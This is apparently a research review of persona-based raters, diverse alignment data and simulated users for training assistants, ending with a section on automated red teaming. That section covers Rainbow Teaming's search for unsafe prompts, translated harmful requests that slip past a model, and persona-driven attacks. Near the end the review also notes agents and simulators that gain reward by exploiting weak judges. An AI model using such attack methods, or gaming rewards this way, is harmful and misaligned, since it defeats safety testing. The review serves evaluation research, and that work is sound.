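Brown and colleagues counted a model as agreeing with a person only if both gave exactly the same label, so answering 2 when the person chose 1 counted as badly as answering 5. By this measure, the best predictor of a model's errors was how much people disagreed about the text. They recognise that this is partly a result of the scoring method. If people's ratings are spread evenly over five options, no single answer can match more than a fifth of them, however well the model captures the disagreement.

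A second favourable result comes from Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real raters and found moderate agreement with those people's ratings on five tasks. With a few exceptions, accuracy was no worse for minority groups. They scored the models by average error, meaning the average number of points between a persona's rating and the real person's:

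| Task | Best model | Always predicting the average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Politeness | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Safety of conversations (three-point scale) | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Quality of doctors' communication | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Toxicity | 0.93 | 1.05 |

On two of the five tasks, the best model did worse than a formula that predicts the same rating for every person and every text. Average error is also a poor test of diversity. Suppose people's ratings of a text are spread evenly from 1 to 5. A rater that always answers 3 has an average error of 1.2 points, while a panel with exactly the right spread of ratings, matched to people at random, has an average error of 1.6. The rater with no diversity gets the better score. The comparison also doesn't include the same models without profiles, so it can't show how much the profiles contributed.

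Averaging many ratings can make profiles look more useful than they do for individuals. Wang and colleagues show why with a simple formula. If a model predicts the average judgment of n people, then

expected squared error = avoidable error + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of individual differences that demographics can't explain. Suppose people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, so that σ² is about 0.25, and profiles halve the avoidable error from 0.02 to 0.01. When predicting one person, the total falls from 0.27 to 0.26, an improvement of 4%. When predicting the average of 81 people, it falls from about 0.023 to 0.013, an improvement of 43%. The model knows just as much about groups in both cases.

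Their experiments follow this pattern. Profiles barely changed how well untrained models predicted individuals, but cut the squared error for the whole pool of raters from 0.191 to 0.132. However, profiles also improved the models' direct estimates of what a broad public would think of a text, which shouldn't depend on who the rater is. Some of the gain therefore seems to be a general correction, as with politeness in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues. Some may also come from averaging, since varied answers can average out to a prediction that 30% of people will say yes, while a rater that always gives the same answer can only predict 0% or 100%.

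How a model uses the profile also matters. Wang and colleagues got their best averages when the model first reasoned about how the text might strike someone with the given profile. Occhipinti and colleagues required their models to answer immediately.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) finds that under common conditions a model predicts a group's overall opinion better than human raters do, including members of the group. One reason is that a model's estimates vary much less than individual people's. Suppose ratings within a group have a standard deviation of one point, and a model's estimate of the group's average is always half a point too high. The model's squared error is 0.25, while the expected squared error of one randomly chosen member's rating is 1. Averaging four members' ratings gives the same expected squared error as the model, and averaging 20 reduces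 it to 0.05. The 20 ratings also show how opinion within the group divides.

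## Can diverse raters help if the answers they choose between are alike?

Twenty ratings from real people show how opinion on an answer divides, but not what the raters would think of answers they never saw. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious rater can only pick the one they dislike least, so a developer could add thousands of religious raters without learning what they wanted.

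The review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a dataset can have diverse participants and still let them express only a narrow range of opinions. *What's In My Human Feedback?* likewise distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express.

### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They put together 60 everyday requests, such as "Who were the Normans?" and a question about which electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. Each person saw 20 of the requests and picked a favourite from four short answers to each.

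For 70% of the requests, the answers differed along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual choice, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions). Two of the four answers expressed opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary reply of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Choosing a traditional or survival answer scored 0, a balanced answer 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression answer 1. A person's position on each dimension was the average of their scores.

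People's positions varied widely within every country but hardly differed between countries, perhaps because the requests were not political. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

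The 41% figure is less reliable than the size of the survey suggests. If the requests were split evenly between the dimensions, each person saw about seven per dimension. The main analysis also excludes every choice of Llama's ordinary reply, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, so a typical American's score on one dimension comes from about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would score below 0.2 or above 0.8 about 30% of the time. The models' scores vary less by chance because they average over many more requests. Some of the contrast between varied people and uniform models is therefore noise, although noise can't explain why the models all lean the same way.

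The ordinary reply was also popular, which shows that the models' usual style suits many people, although it had an advantage because it often gave people a second answer that leaned the same way. When Zhang and colleagues included these choices, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial minority in each country still preferred survival-oriented answers.

### Four answers in one go

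For alignment data, a more useful figure is how often a set of answers includes a given value, which doesn't depend on the survey. Zhang and colleagues sampled answers from each model in sets of four, usually the most that raters see at once. On average, 15% of sets included at least one traditional answer, and 30% included at least one survival-oriented answer. Making the models choose their words more randomly didn't reliably help, since different words can express the same values.

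If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, a 15% chance of at least one traditional answer per set would mean a chance of about 4% for each answer. A developer would then have to show raters 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. They would need even more if the chance varied between requests, as it surely does.

The alternative is to have one model write all four answers together, using the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because once the set includes one kind of answer, another of the same kind becomes less likely. This method raised the figures to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones, although the instruction didn't mention either kind.

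For example, GPT-4o replied to someone who was procrastinating and wanted to chat. Four independent replies all began "Of course!" and asked much the same question. When the model wrote four replies together, one suggested talking through the task, another proposed starting with just five minutes of work, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity.

The models can evidently write the missing answers. Llama wrote the traditional and survival-oriented answers in the survey, and the researchers picked them by hand. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) documents the same gap more generally, finding that these models can describe a range of answers that they don't produce when asked for one at a time. A model writing a set of answers can take the earlier ones into account, which it can't do when each request starts afresh.

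### What could training learn from PRISM?

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a serious attempt to diversify the raters. The project recruited 1,500 people and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. According to Kirk, Liu and colleagues in *PRISM-X* (2026), participants from 75 countries wrote their own opening messages and rated replies from up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21. The American and British samples matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, though the full sample leans White, Western and English-speaking. But the models wrote their opening replies independently of one another.

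Zhang and colleagues reused PRISM's opening messages to test whether this matters for training. They compared the original replies from 21 models with two new sets from Llama 3.3 70B, one sampled independently and one written four at a time. In each set, GPT-4o picked the answer closest to a chosen value, such as traditional values. The researchers then used these picks to steer two Llama models in four ways:

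- Prompt steering puts ten of the chosen answers in the prompt as examples.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen answers.
- Direct Preference Optimization trains it on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write new answers and rewards those that the judge prefers to answers in the dataset.

GPT-4o then compared the steered models with the originals. The table gives the share of comparisons the steered models won, averaged across the four values and both models. A result of 50% means steering had no effect.

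| Method | Llama, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | Llama, four at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

The models learned little from the independent answers because those answers were often too alike. If four replies are equally secular, for example, none is the most traditional. The researchers broke such ties arbitrarily, and training on arbitrary picks can't move a model in any particular direction.

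Negatively correlated answers from one model beat independent answers from 21 models in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was prompt steering of the smaller model towards survival values, where the negatively correlated answers had a win rate of 43%, compared with 49% for the independent ones. Gains were smallest for secular-rational values, which the models already favoured. The comparison with 21 models is not quite fair, since PRISM's older models were instructed to keep their replies under 50 words. The two Llama columns give a fairer comparison and show a slightly larger gap.

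In this experiment GPT-4o, rather than a person, picked the answers and also scored the results, so a model could win by learning GPT-4o's quirks. Zhang and colleagues reply that the experiment tests whether training can learn the judge's preferences at all, which doesn't require the judge to be right. This defends the negative result well but the positive one less well, because GPT-4o agreed with hand labels only 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension.

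Using only two dimensions also makes failure more informative than success. If a model can't learn two of the broadest differences in human values from the data, the data have a serious gap. But success on those two doesn't show that asking for "diverse values" also produces useful variety in, say, humour or bluntness. Zhang and colleagues call their positive result comparatively weak for this reason.

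Training on PRISM's ratings did change models in other ways. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants two years later and found that they preferred models trained on PRISM to the original model. The trained models also wrote longer answers, flattered users more and did more to build a relationship with them. Fitting a model to each person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's ratings together. The narrow choice of answers may be one reason, but PRISM also has few ratings per person, with a median of six conversations.

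### Do different models supply different answers?

Combining models from many companies may widen the choice less than expected, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers to the same request from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models from Alibaba wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

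Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarity scores exaggerate the convergence. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Some convergence remains, because pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

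Sorting answers by content avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80% of the metaphors compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this result is close to a worst case.

Neither study has a human baseline, so people might choose the river just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers, but they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models and didn't use any of them.

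A set of candidate answers, however, needs to cover the kinds of answer that different people prefer, and matching how common each preference is doesn't ensure that. If a model gave each kind of answer exactly as often as people prefer it, a set of four independent answers would include the favourite of a 10% minority only 34% of the time.

Raters also don't need very different answers to disagree. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers, and the raters often disagreed about which answer was better. That disagreement is worth recording, but it can only be about differences between the answers they were shown.

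### People choosing among synthetic answers

Synthetic variety is much safer in the answers than in the votes. An artificial rater can flip a majority with an objection that no real person holds. If nobody wants an artificial answer, people can ignore it, and it mostly just wastes one of the four places in the set.

Zhang and colleagues used this division of labour to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At the start of each conversation, raters chose between three answers that Llama had written together and one ordinary reply. In later turns, Llama wrote all four together. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same answers, so researchers can see how their preferences differ.

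Recruiting varied people was still difficult. Many annotators over 55 needed help by video call to use the software, 69% of the Indian annotators were men, and all annotators had to know some English. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education.

An early comparison suggests that training a model on human choices among varied answers doesn't guarantee that it will represent a country well. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn real people's answers to a values survey into about 500,000 artificial dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. They trained one model on a country's share of this data and another on that country's share of Community Alignment. Evaluators in India picked the PLURAL model's answers as more typical of their country's values 62% of the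 time. Evaluators in Brazil did so 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

This test favours PLURAL because PLURAL isolates values from a survey, while Community Alignment records which everyday replies people like. The test also doesn't show that human input is unnecessary, since PLURAL's preferences come from survey respondents. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced those respondents with invented personas, the model's match to India's cultural profile improved by 7% rather than 18%.

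Negatively correlated sampling also leaves out any answer that the model doesn't generate. In a small study before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues let about 200 people in each country describe a better answer if none of the options suited them. Raters for Community Alignment couldn't do this, but they explained 44% of their choices in their own words, which gives developers some chance of noticing missing answers.

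## Do assistants trained with simulated users work for real ones?

Users steer a conversation with each message, whereas raters only pick an answer. An assistant trained with a simulated user is therefore in much the same position as an agent that learns to cook with artificial partners. The test is whether what the assistant learned also works with people.

A simulated user is usually a chat model instructed to play a person with a goal, such as writing a personal statement. Developers train chat models to be clear and helpful, and the models tend to stay that way when they play the user, whereas real people phrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience.

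### Changing only the simulated user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. In each practice conversation, the simulated user was given a short description of its goal, and the assistant had to work out that goal from the user's messages. After at most five exchanges, two judge models that were also given the goal scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring behaviour more likely.

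The four simulated users were all versions of a single 14-billion-parameter model:

- The basic role-player writes every message itself. Its instructions tell it to be vague at first, put in little effort and sometimes make mistakes.
- The second role-player starts with a real person's opening message and writes only the rest.
- The third also gets a random persona, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers.
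- The fine-tuned simulator also starts with a real opening message, but it has learned to predict what users wrote in about 269,000 real conversations. These come from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models.

For the human test, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people on Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person worked with two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply.

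The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the training produced no clear improvement in participants' judgment. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player. Participants often described its replies as more personal and natural, though some found them too long. Similarly, in the kitchen game, adding human recordings to GAMMA's training data improved the agent in at least one kitchen.

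A 58% win rate is a modest gain, and it comes from a small assistant, three writing tasks and one language. Suh and colleagues also trained only one assistant with each simulator, so their confidence intervals reflect variation between conversations but not between training runs. Some of the gain could therefore be due to chance in training.

The human test also couldn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of real opening messages, which the fine-tuned simulator had and the basic role-player didn't. Only the tests without human participants included all four trained assistants. The main one was WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real WildChat conversations. Each task has a checklist of about 11 requirements, and three judge models not used in training checked how many each reply met.

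| Training partner | Wins against the original assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Basic role-player | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Replacing the basic role-player with the fine-tuned simulator raises the share of requirements met by 7.9 percentage points. Real openings account for 3.0 of these points, personas for 1.1 and fine-tuning for 3.8. The evidence that personas help is weak, although Suh and colleagues count them among the methods that do. The assistant trained with personas won only 51.0% of direct comparisons with the one trained without them, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Much of the variety that personas add may be superficial.

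WildBench gives the fine-tuned simulator an advantage because its tasks come from the same collection of conversations as the simulator's training data. This may partly explain why the assistant trained with it beat the original by a wider margin there than with the people from Prolific. Its gains over the assistant trained with the basic role-player were largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role play and editing. The two assistants did about equally well in mathematics and programming, where an answer is usually right or wrong.

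Using a stronger model to play the user didn't help. When Suh and colleagues gave the persona role to newer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the trained assistants had win rates of 60.0% and 63.3% against the original, compared with 61.3% before. Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants, with win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger chat model writes more fluently without becoming more like a typical user, while a larger fine-tuned model learns more about how real users behave.

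They also ran the equivalent of cross-play, pairing each assistant with simulated users it hadn't trained with. The table gives average judge scores out of 100. The last row is for a second simulator, which was fine-tuned on later conversations with different assistants. None of the assistants in the table trained with it.

| User in the test | Original assistant | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
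|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the basic role-player does 20 points better than the original when tested with that same role-player. Most earlier studies tested their assistants only with the simulator used in training. With the second fine-tuned simulator, which was new to the assistant, the gain is still 12 points, but people noticed no difference. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator did pick out the best of the three assistants that people tried. One possible reason for the inflated gain is that the judges were the same models that had scored the training conversations, so the assistant may have learned to write what those models score highly.

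### How unlike people are simulated users?

Suh and colleagues judged simulators by the assistants trained with them, but it is more common to compare simulated users with people directly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which a model plays a customer and a customer-service agent handles flight bookings and shop orders. They had 451 people in the United States and 31 models play the customer, all with the same 165 tasks and the same agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

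Their index of likeness to people is the average of six scores out of 100. Four of them compare behaviour: how the customers write, how they share information, how they handle uncertainty and clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. For each measured behaviour, such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase,

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the figure for people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings of the same conversations.

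The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is the realistic ceiling.

The simulated customers were wordier and more cooperative than the real ones. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one task, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and a person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote, "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273." GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight. Simulators also tended to give identifying details in their first messages, before the agent asked.

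When the agent opened the wrong booking, a person replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised and suggested something else the agent could do. These examples are clearer than Zhou and colleagues' statistics on reactions to errors, which came from searching all messages for certain words, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

Simulated users are also talkative in a different setting. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compares people and simulated users as they carry out tasks in a virtual world with an assistant's help. The simulated users announced what they were about to do in 23.8% of their utterances, compared with 1.3% for people.

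Simulated users who are too easy to deal with make an agent look better than it is. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and it completed more tasks with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Models also rated the agent generously. When asked whether the agent seemed human-like (no, partially or yes), GPT-5.1 rated it more than one step higher on average than the people who had talked to the agent. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

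τ-bench scores an agent automatically by comparing the final state of the database with the expected one. This check is no substitute for people's ratings either. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed it to be successful, and they rated quality nearly the same whether the agent had passed or failed.

In a small trial of 50 tasks, telling a simulated user to behave more like a person lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people.

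The index is also a weak measure of diversity. Its behaviour scores compare averages over all conversations, so a simulator could get a perfect politeness score by playing the same moderately polite customer every time.

UserLM-8B, another simulator fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, was among the 31 models and scored only 62.0, which seems to contradict Suh and colleagues. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute such results to trouble following detailed role instructions, which open-ended chats don't require. Suh and colleagues warn that their simulator would struggle with τ-bench for the same reason. Messages from real users evidently help most when they come from the kind of conversation the developer wants to simulate.

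### Which users does the simulation miss?

Simulated users can resemble real users on average but resemble some groups much less than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete shopping tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Participants in the other countries were aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks from a pool of 18.

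Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent had succeeded in five trials with GPT-4o as the user. The calibration error is the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people, averaged over the six levels. The table compares participants aged 18 to 34.

| Group | Calibration error (percentage points) | Agent's success rate |
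|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| United States, AAVE | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Simulation was worst for speakers of AAVE and Indian English. Across all ages, the calibration error was 20.3 points for AAVE speakers and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers, at 39.4% compared with 50.6%. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 33.4% and 52.1%, although that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The difference between the dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But every AAVE speaker was Black and every speaker of Standard American English was White, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race.

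The ranking of countries is less certain. Forty people each did four tasks, which gives about 27 conversations per difficulty level. With samples that small, even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of 4 or 5 points by chance. The gap between India and Kenya is 3.3 points, and the differences in success rates between countries were not statistically significant.

The way Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty also inflates the errors. If GPT-4o failed a task in all five trials, that may have been bad luck, and it would probably do better in a new test, even with the same simulated user. Likewise, it would tend to do worse on tasks where it had succeeded all five times. This probably explains part of the finding that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks, where people succeeded 31% of the time. It can't easily explain the difference between dialects, because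 participants from all groups did tasks from the same pool.

Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated users. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone in 49% of cases and the user alone in 40%. With people, the figures were 24% and 62%. A developer who relies on simulation will therefore tend to work on the agent's execution and may overlook how often people misread the task or leave out part of it.

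The simulated user in this study was GPT-4o without a persona, because Seshadri and colleagues had removed cues about identity and behaviour from the task instructions. The results show that a default simulated user represents some groups worse than others, but not whether a persona with the right dialect would do better. Telling the simulated user to be less polite did reduce the error for some of the worst-served groups. The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the user. On the full set of shopping tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

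### Rewarding an agent for not asking

A simulated user who volunteers everything can harm the agent's training even if the final result is correct. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had seven models play the user in 375 customer-service tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average score ranged from 64% to 80%, depending on which model played the user.

Jain and Sandhu then checked whether the simulated users had followed their instructions, one of which was to wait for the agent to ask before giving information. In 24% of the successful conversations, the user had broken at least one rule. The most common fault was giving information too early. One user opened the conversation with its name and phone number. More seriously, some users claimed to have done things they hadn't, such as switching off a phone's airplane mode.

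Early disclosure barely affected the agent's success rate, so it doesn't show up in the usual scores. But when the user gave information early, successful agents made about one fewer tool call (such as a database lookup) and asked slightly fewer questions. An agent trained with such users would earn its full reward without learning to find things out. Teiletche and colleagues saw a similar result with the cook that never learned to put onions in a pot.

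Jain and Sandhu haven't yet trained agents with more and less obedient simulated users to see whether this happens. Their score also measures obedience, not realism. Real customers sometimes volunteer information, so a simulated user that never does may get a perfect score and still be unrealistic. The best population for training would probably include some users who say too much and some who say too little.

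### Simulators built for training

In autumn 2026, several groups published user simulators designed to train assistants better. For *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) first trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a large collection of human conversations. They then used 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. The simulator learned to produce a thought, hidden from the assistant, before each message.

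A language model identified 13 kinds of difficult user behaviour in the same conversations. The most common, at 41% of cases, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included adding requirements after the assistant had made progress and not properly answering its questions. Phan and colleagues rewarded the simulator for showing these behaviours at plausible moments in customer-service conversations, which adds variety to what the assistant must handle.

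MIMESIS scored 80.2 and people scored 91.8 on a five-part version of Zhou and colleagues' index that leaves out the ratings. Another recent simulator, Osim-8B, scored 80.4, and the best general-purpose model, GPT-5.5, scored 76.7. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 76.0 on the six-part index. MIMESIS did especially well on users' reactions to errors but scored only 52 on writing style, compared with 87 for people.

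Phan and colleagues also report that MIMESIS matches the difficulty of real users much better than the leading commercial models do. When three of those models played the user, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on 82% to 84% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 63.6% when people did. However, Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. If the figure comes from their study, the newer agent may account for some of the gap.

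To test MIMESIS as a training partner, Phan and colleagues trained one agent with it and another with GPT-5.5 as the user. They then tested both agents in eight environments with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. The average rose to 31.1 when training used another model's notes on how each reply could have been better, which were based on the simulated user's private thoughts. Doing better with nine unfamiliar partners is good evidence that the agent hasn't just adapted to one of them. But no people took part in this test, and Suh and colleagues had found that people didn't notice a 12-point gain measured with an unfamiliar simulator.

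In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained simulators that also rate the assistant after every turn. A dissatisfied user may rephrase the request without complaining, so the next message doesn't fully show how satisfied they are. WildChat doesn't record what users thought, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the thoughts and ratings for the training data, based on the conversations.

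Naous and colleagues compared the simulators' ratings with those of real users in 909 conversations about mathematics and writing. The correlation was 0.38 for their smallest simulator and 0.24 for a model of the same size that was only prompted to play a user. At the largest size, the correlation was 0.38 for the simulator and 0.34 for the prompted model, a difference that could be due to chance.

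The only test of the trained assistants was WildBench, with a model as judge. The original assistant met 28.8% of the requirements. This rose to 39.8% after training with a prompted user simulator and a separate judge, and to 40.6% with a simulator fine-tuned on real messages and the same kind of judge. When the new simulator supplied both the messages and the ratings, it rose to 41.4%. Training with even the prompted simulator therefore produced almost all of the improvement. The new method's clearest advantage is that it needs no separate judge, which cut the computation by more than half.

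Naous and colleagues describe their results as consistent with those of Suh and colleagues, and the kinds of simulator do rank in the same order. But Naous and colleagues gained less than one point by fine-tuning the simulated user on real messages instead of only prompting it. The gain was about five points in the closest comparison by Suh and colleagues, where both simulators started with real openings. Naous and colleagues also used a smaller assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters, and different simulators and judges, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

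The other recent work mostly uses people as a standard for comparison. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses a model to rate how closely simulated users match the real users they imitate, after checking the model's ratings against people's preferences. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) presents UserLM-2.0, which learns partly from a second model that classifies conversations as simulated or real. If the second model isn't updated during training, the simulator learns to exploit that model's weaknesses, and the simulated conversations become easier to recognise as artificial.

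Tests of trained assistants with real people are still scarce, and some are tiny. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), which uses simulated users to teach an assistant to ask better questions, emphasizes the assistant's effect on real users, while an earlier preliminary study had only five participants. Neither Phan and colleagues nor Naous and colleagues report testing their trained assistants with people. Even a simulator that passes such a test may not stay realistic, because it was trained on people's responses to the assistants of its time. As the new assistant changes during training, its replies may become unlike those in the simulator's training data, making the simulated user's reactions unreliable. Suh and colleagues propose starting practice conversations partway through real ones, or regularly retraining the simulator on new conversations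 with people.

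## Do automated red teams find the problems that different people find?

Automated red teams look for ways to make an assistant fail, whereas simulated users mostly play people who want it to work. Synthetic diversity should help with finding faults, since that depends on covering the range of possible inputs (support coverage). A model can also make thousands of attempts in the time a person needs for a few. But those attempts may miss the faults that people with different knowledge and fears would find.

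### Filling a grid

A program rewarded only for successful attacks soon repeats the same attack with small changes. The usual remedy is quality-diversity search, which builds a collection of effective prompts that differ from one another. Rainbow Teaming (2024) does this with a grid. Each row is a type of risk, such as fraud or discrimination, and each column is a style of prompt. With ten of each, the grid has 100 cells.

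The search starts from a few seed prompts. In each round, it picks a prompt and a target cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's risk and style. The model under test answers the new prompt, and a judge, usually another language model, scores how unsafe the answer is. If the new prompt draws a less safe answer than the prompt already in the cell, it replaces that prompt. A later version, RainbowPlus, keeps several prompts per cell.

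Prompts compete only within their cell, so a very effective prompt about a common risk can't displace a moderately effective one about a rare risk. But nothing in the search preserves variety that the grid has no cells for. If the grid has no dimension for language, a Yoruba prompt and an English prompt with the same risk and style compete for one cell, and a full grid may contain only English prompts. If the designers add five more languages, the grid grows to 600 cells, of which the old grid covered a sixth.

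Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested what an English-only search can miss. A program translated 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Another model judged that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to the English requests but 35 to the 375 translations (9%). No speakers of the five languages checked the translations or the judgments, so the 9% figure is rough. The reported p-value of 0.0013 is too low because it treats five translations of one request as independent.

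The test took two hours on a laptop, so automation searched the new dimension easily once a person had added it. Gaikwad argues that noticing a missing dimension usually takes familiarity with a place where it matters. A language model asked what the grid lacks would surely suggest other languages, but it might not think of a prejudice that is common in one country and unknown elsewhere. Gaikwad accepts that the argument would fail if an automated attacker with an English-centred list of harms found local harms as often as local people do, and the small translation test doesn't show whether one would.

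### Adding personas to the search

In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to widen the search with PersonaTeaming, a method that adds a step to RainbowPlus in which the rewriting model adopts a persona. Some personas are experts with a professional background and a motive. Others are ordinary users, described by details such as age, religion, politics and wealth. The researchers wrote two of each kind by hand.

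The method can also generate personas while it runs. A model proposes a new persona for the current prompt, scores how well the old and new personas suit that prompt, and keeps the better one.

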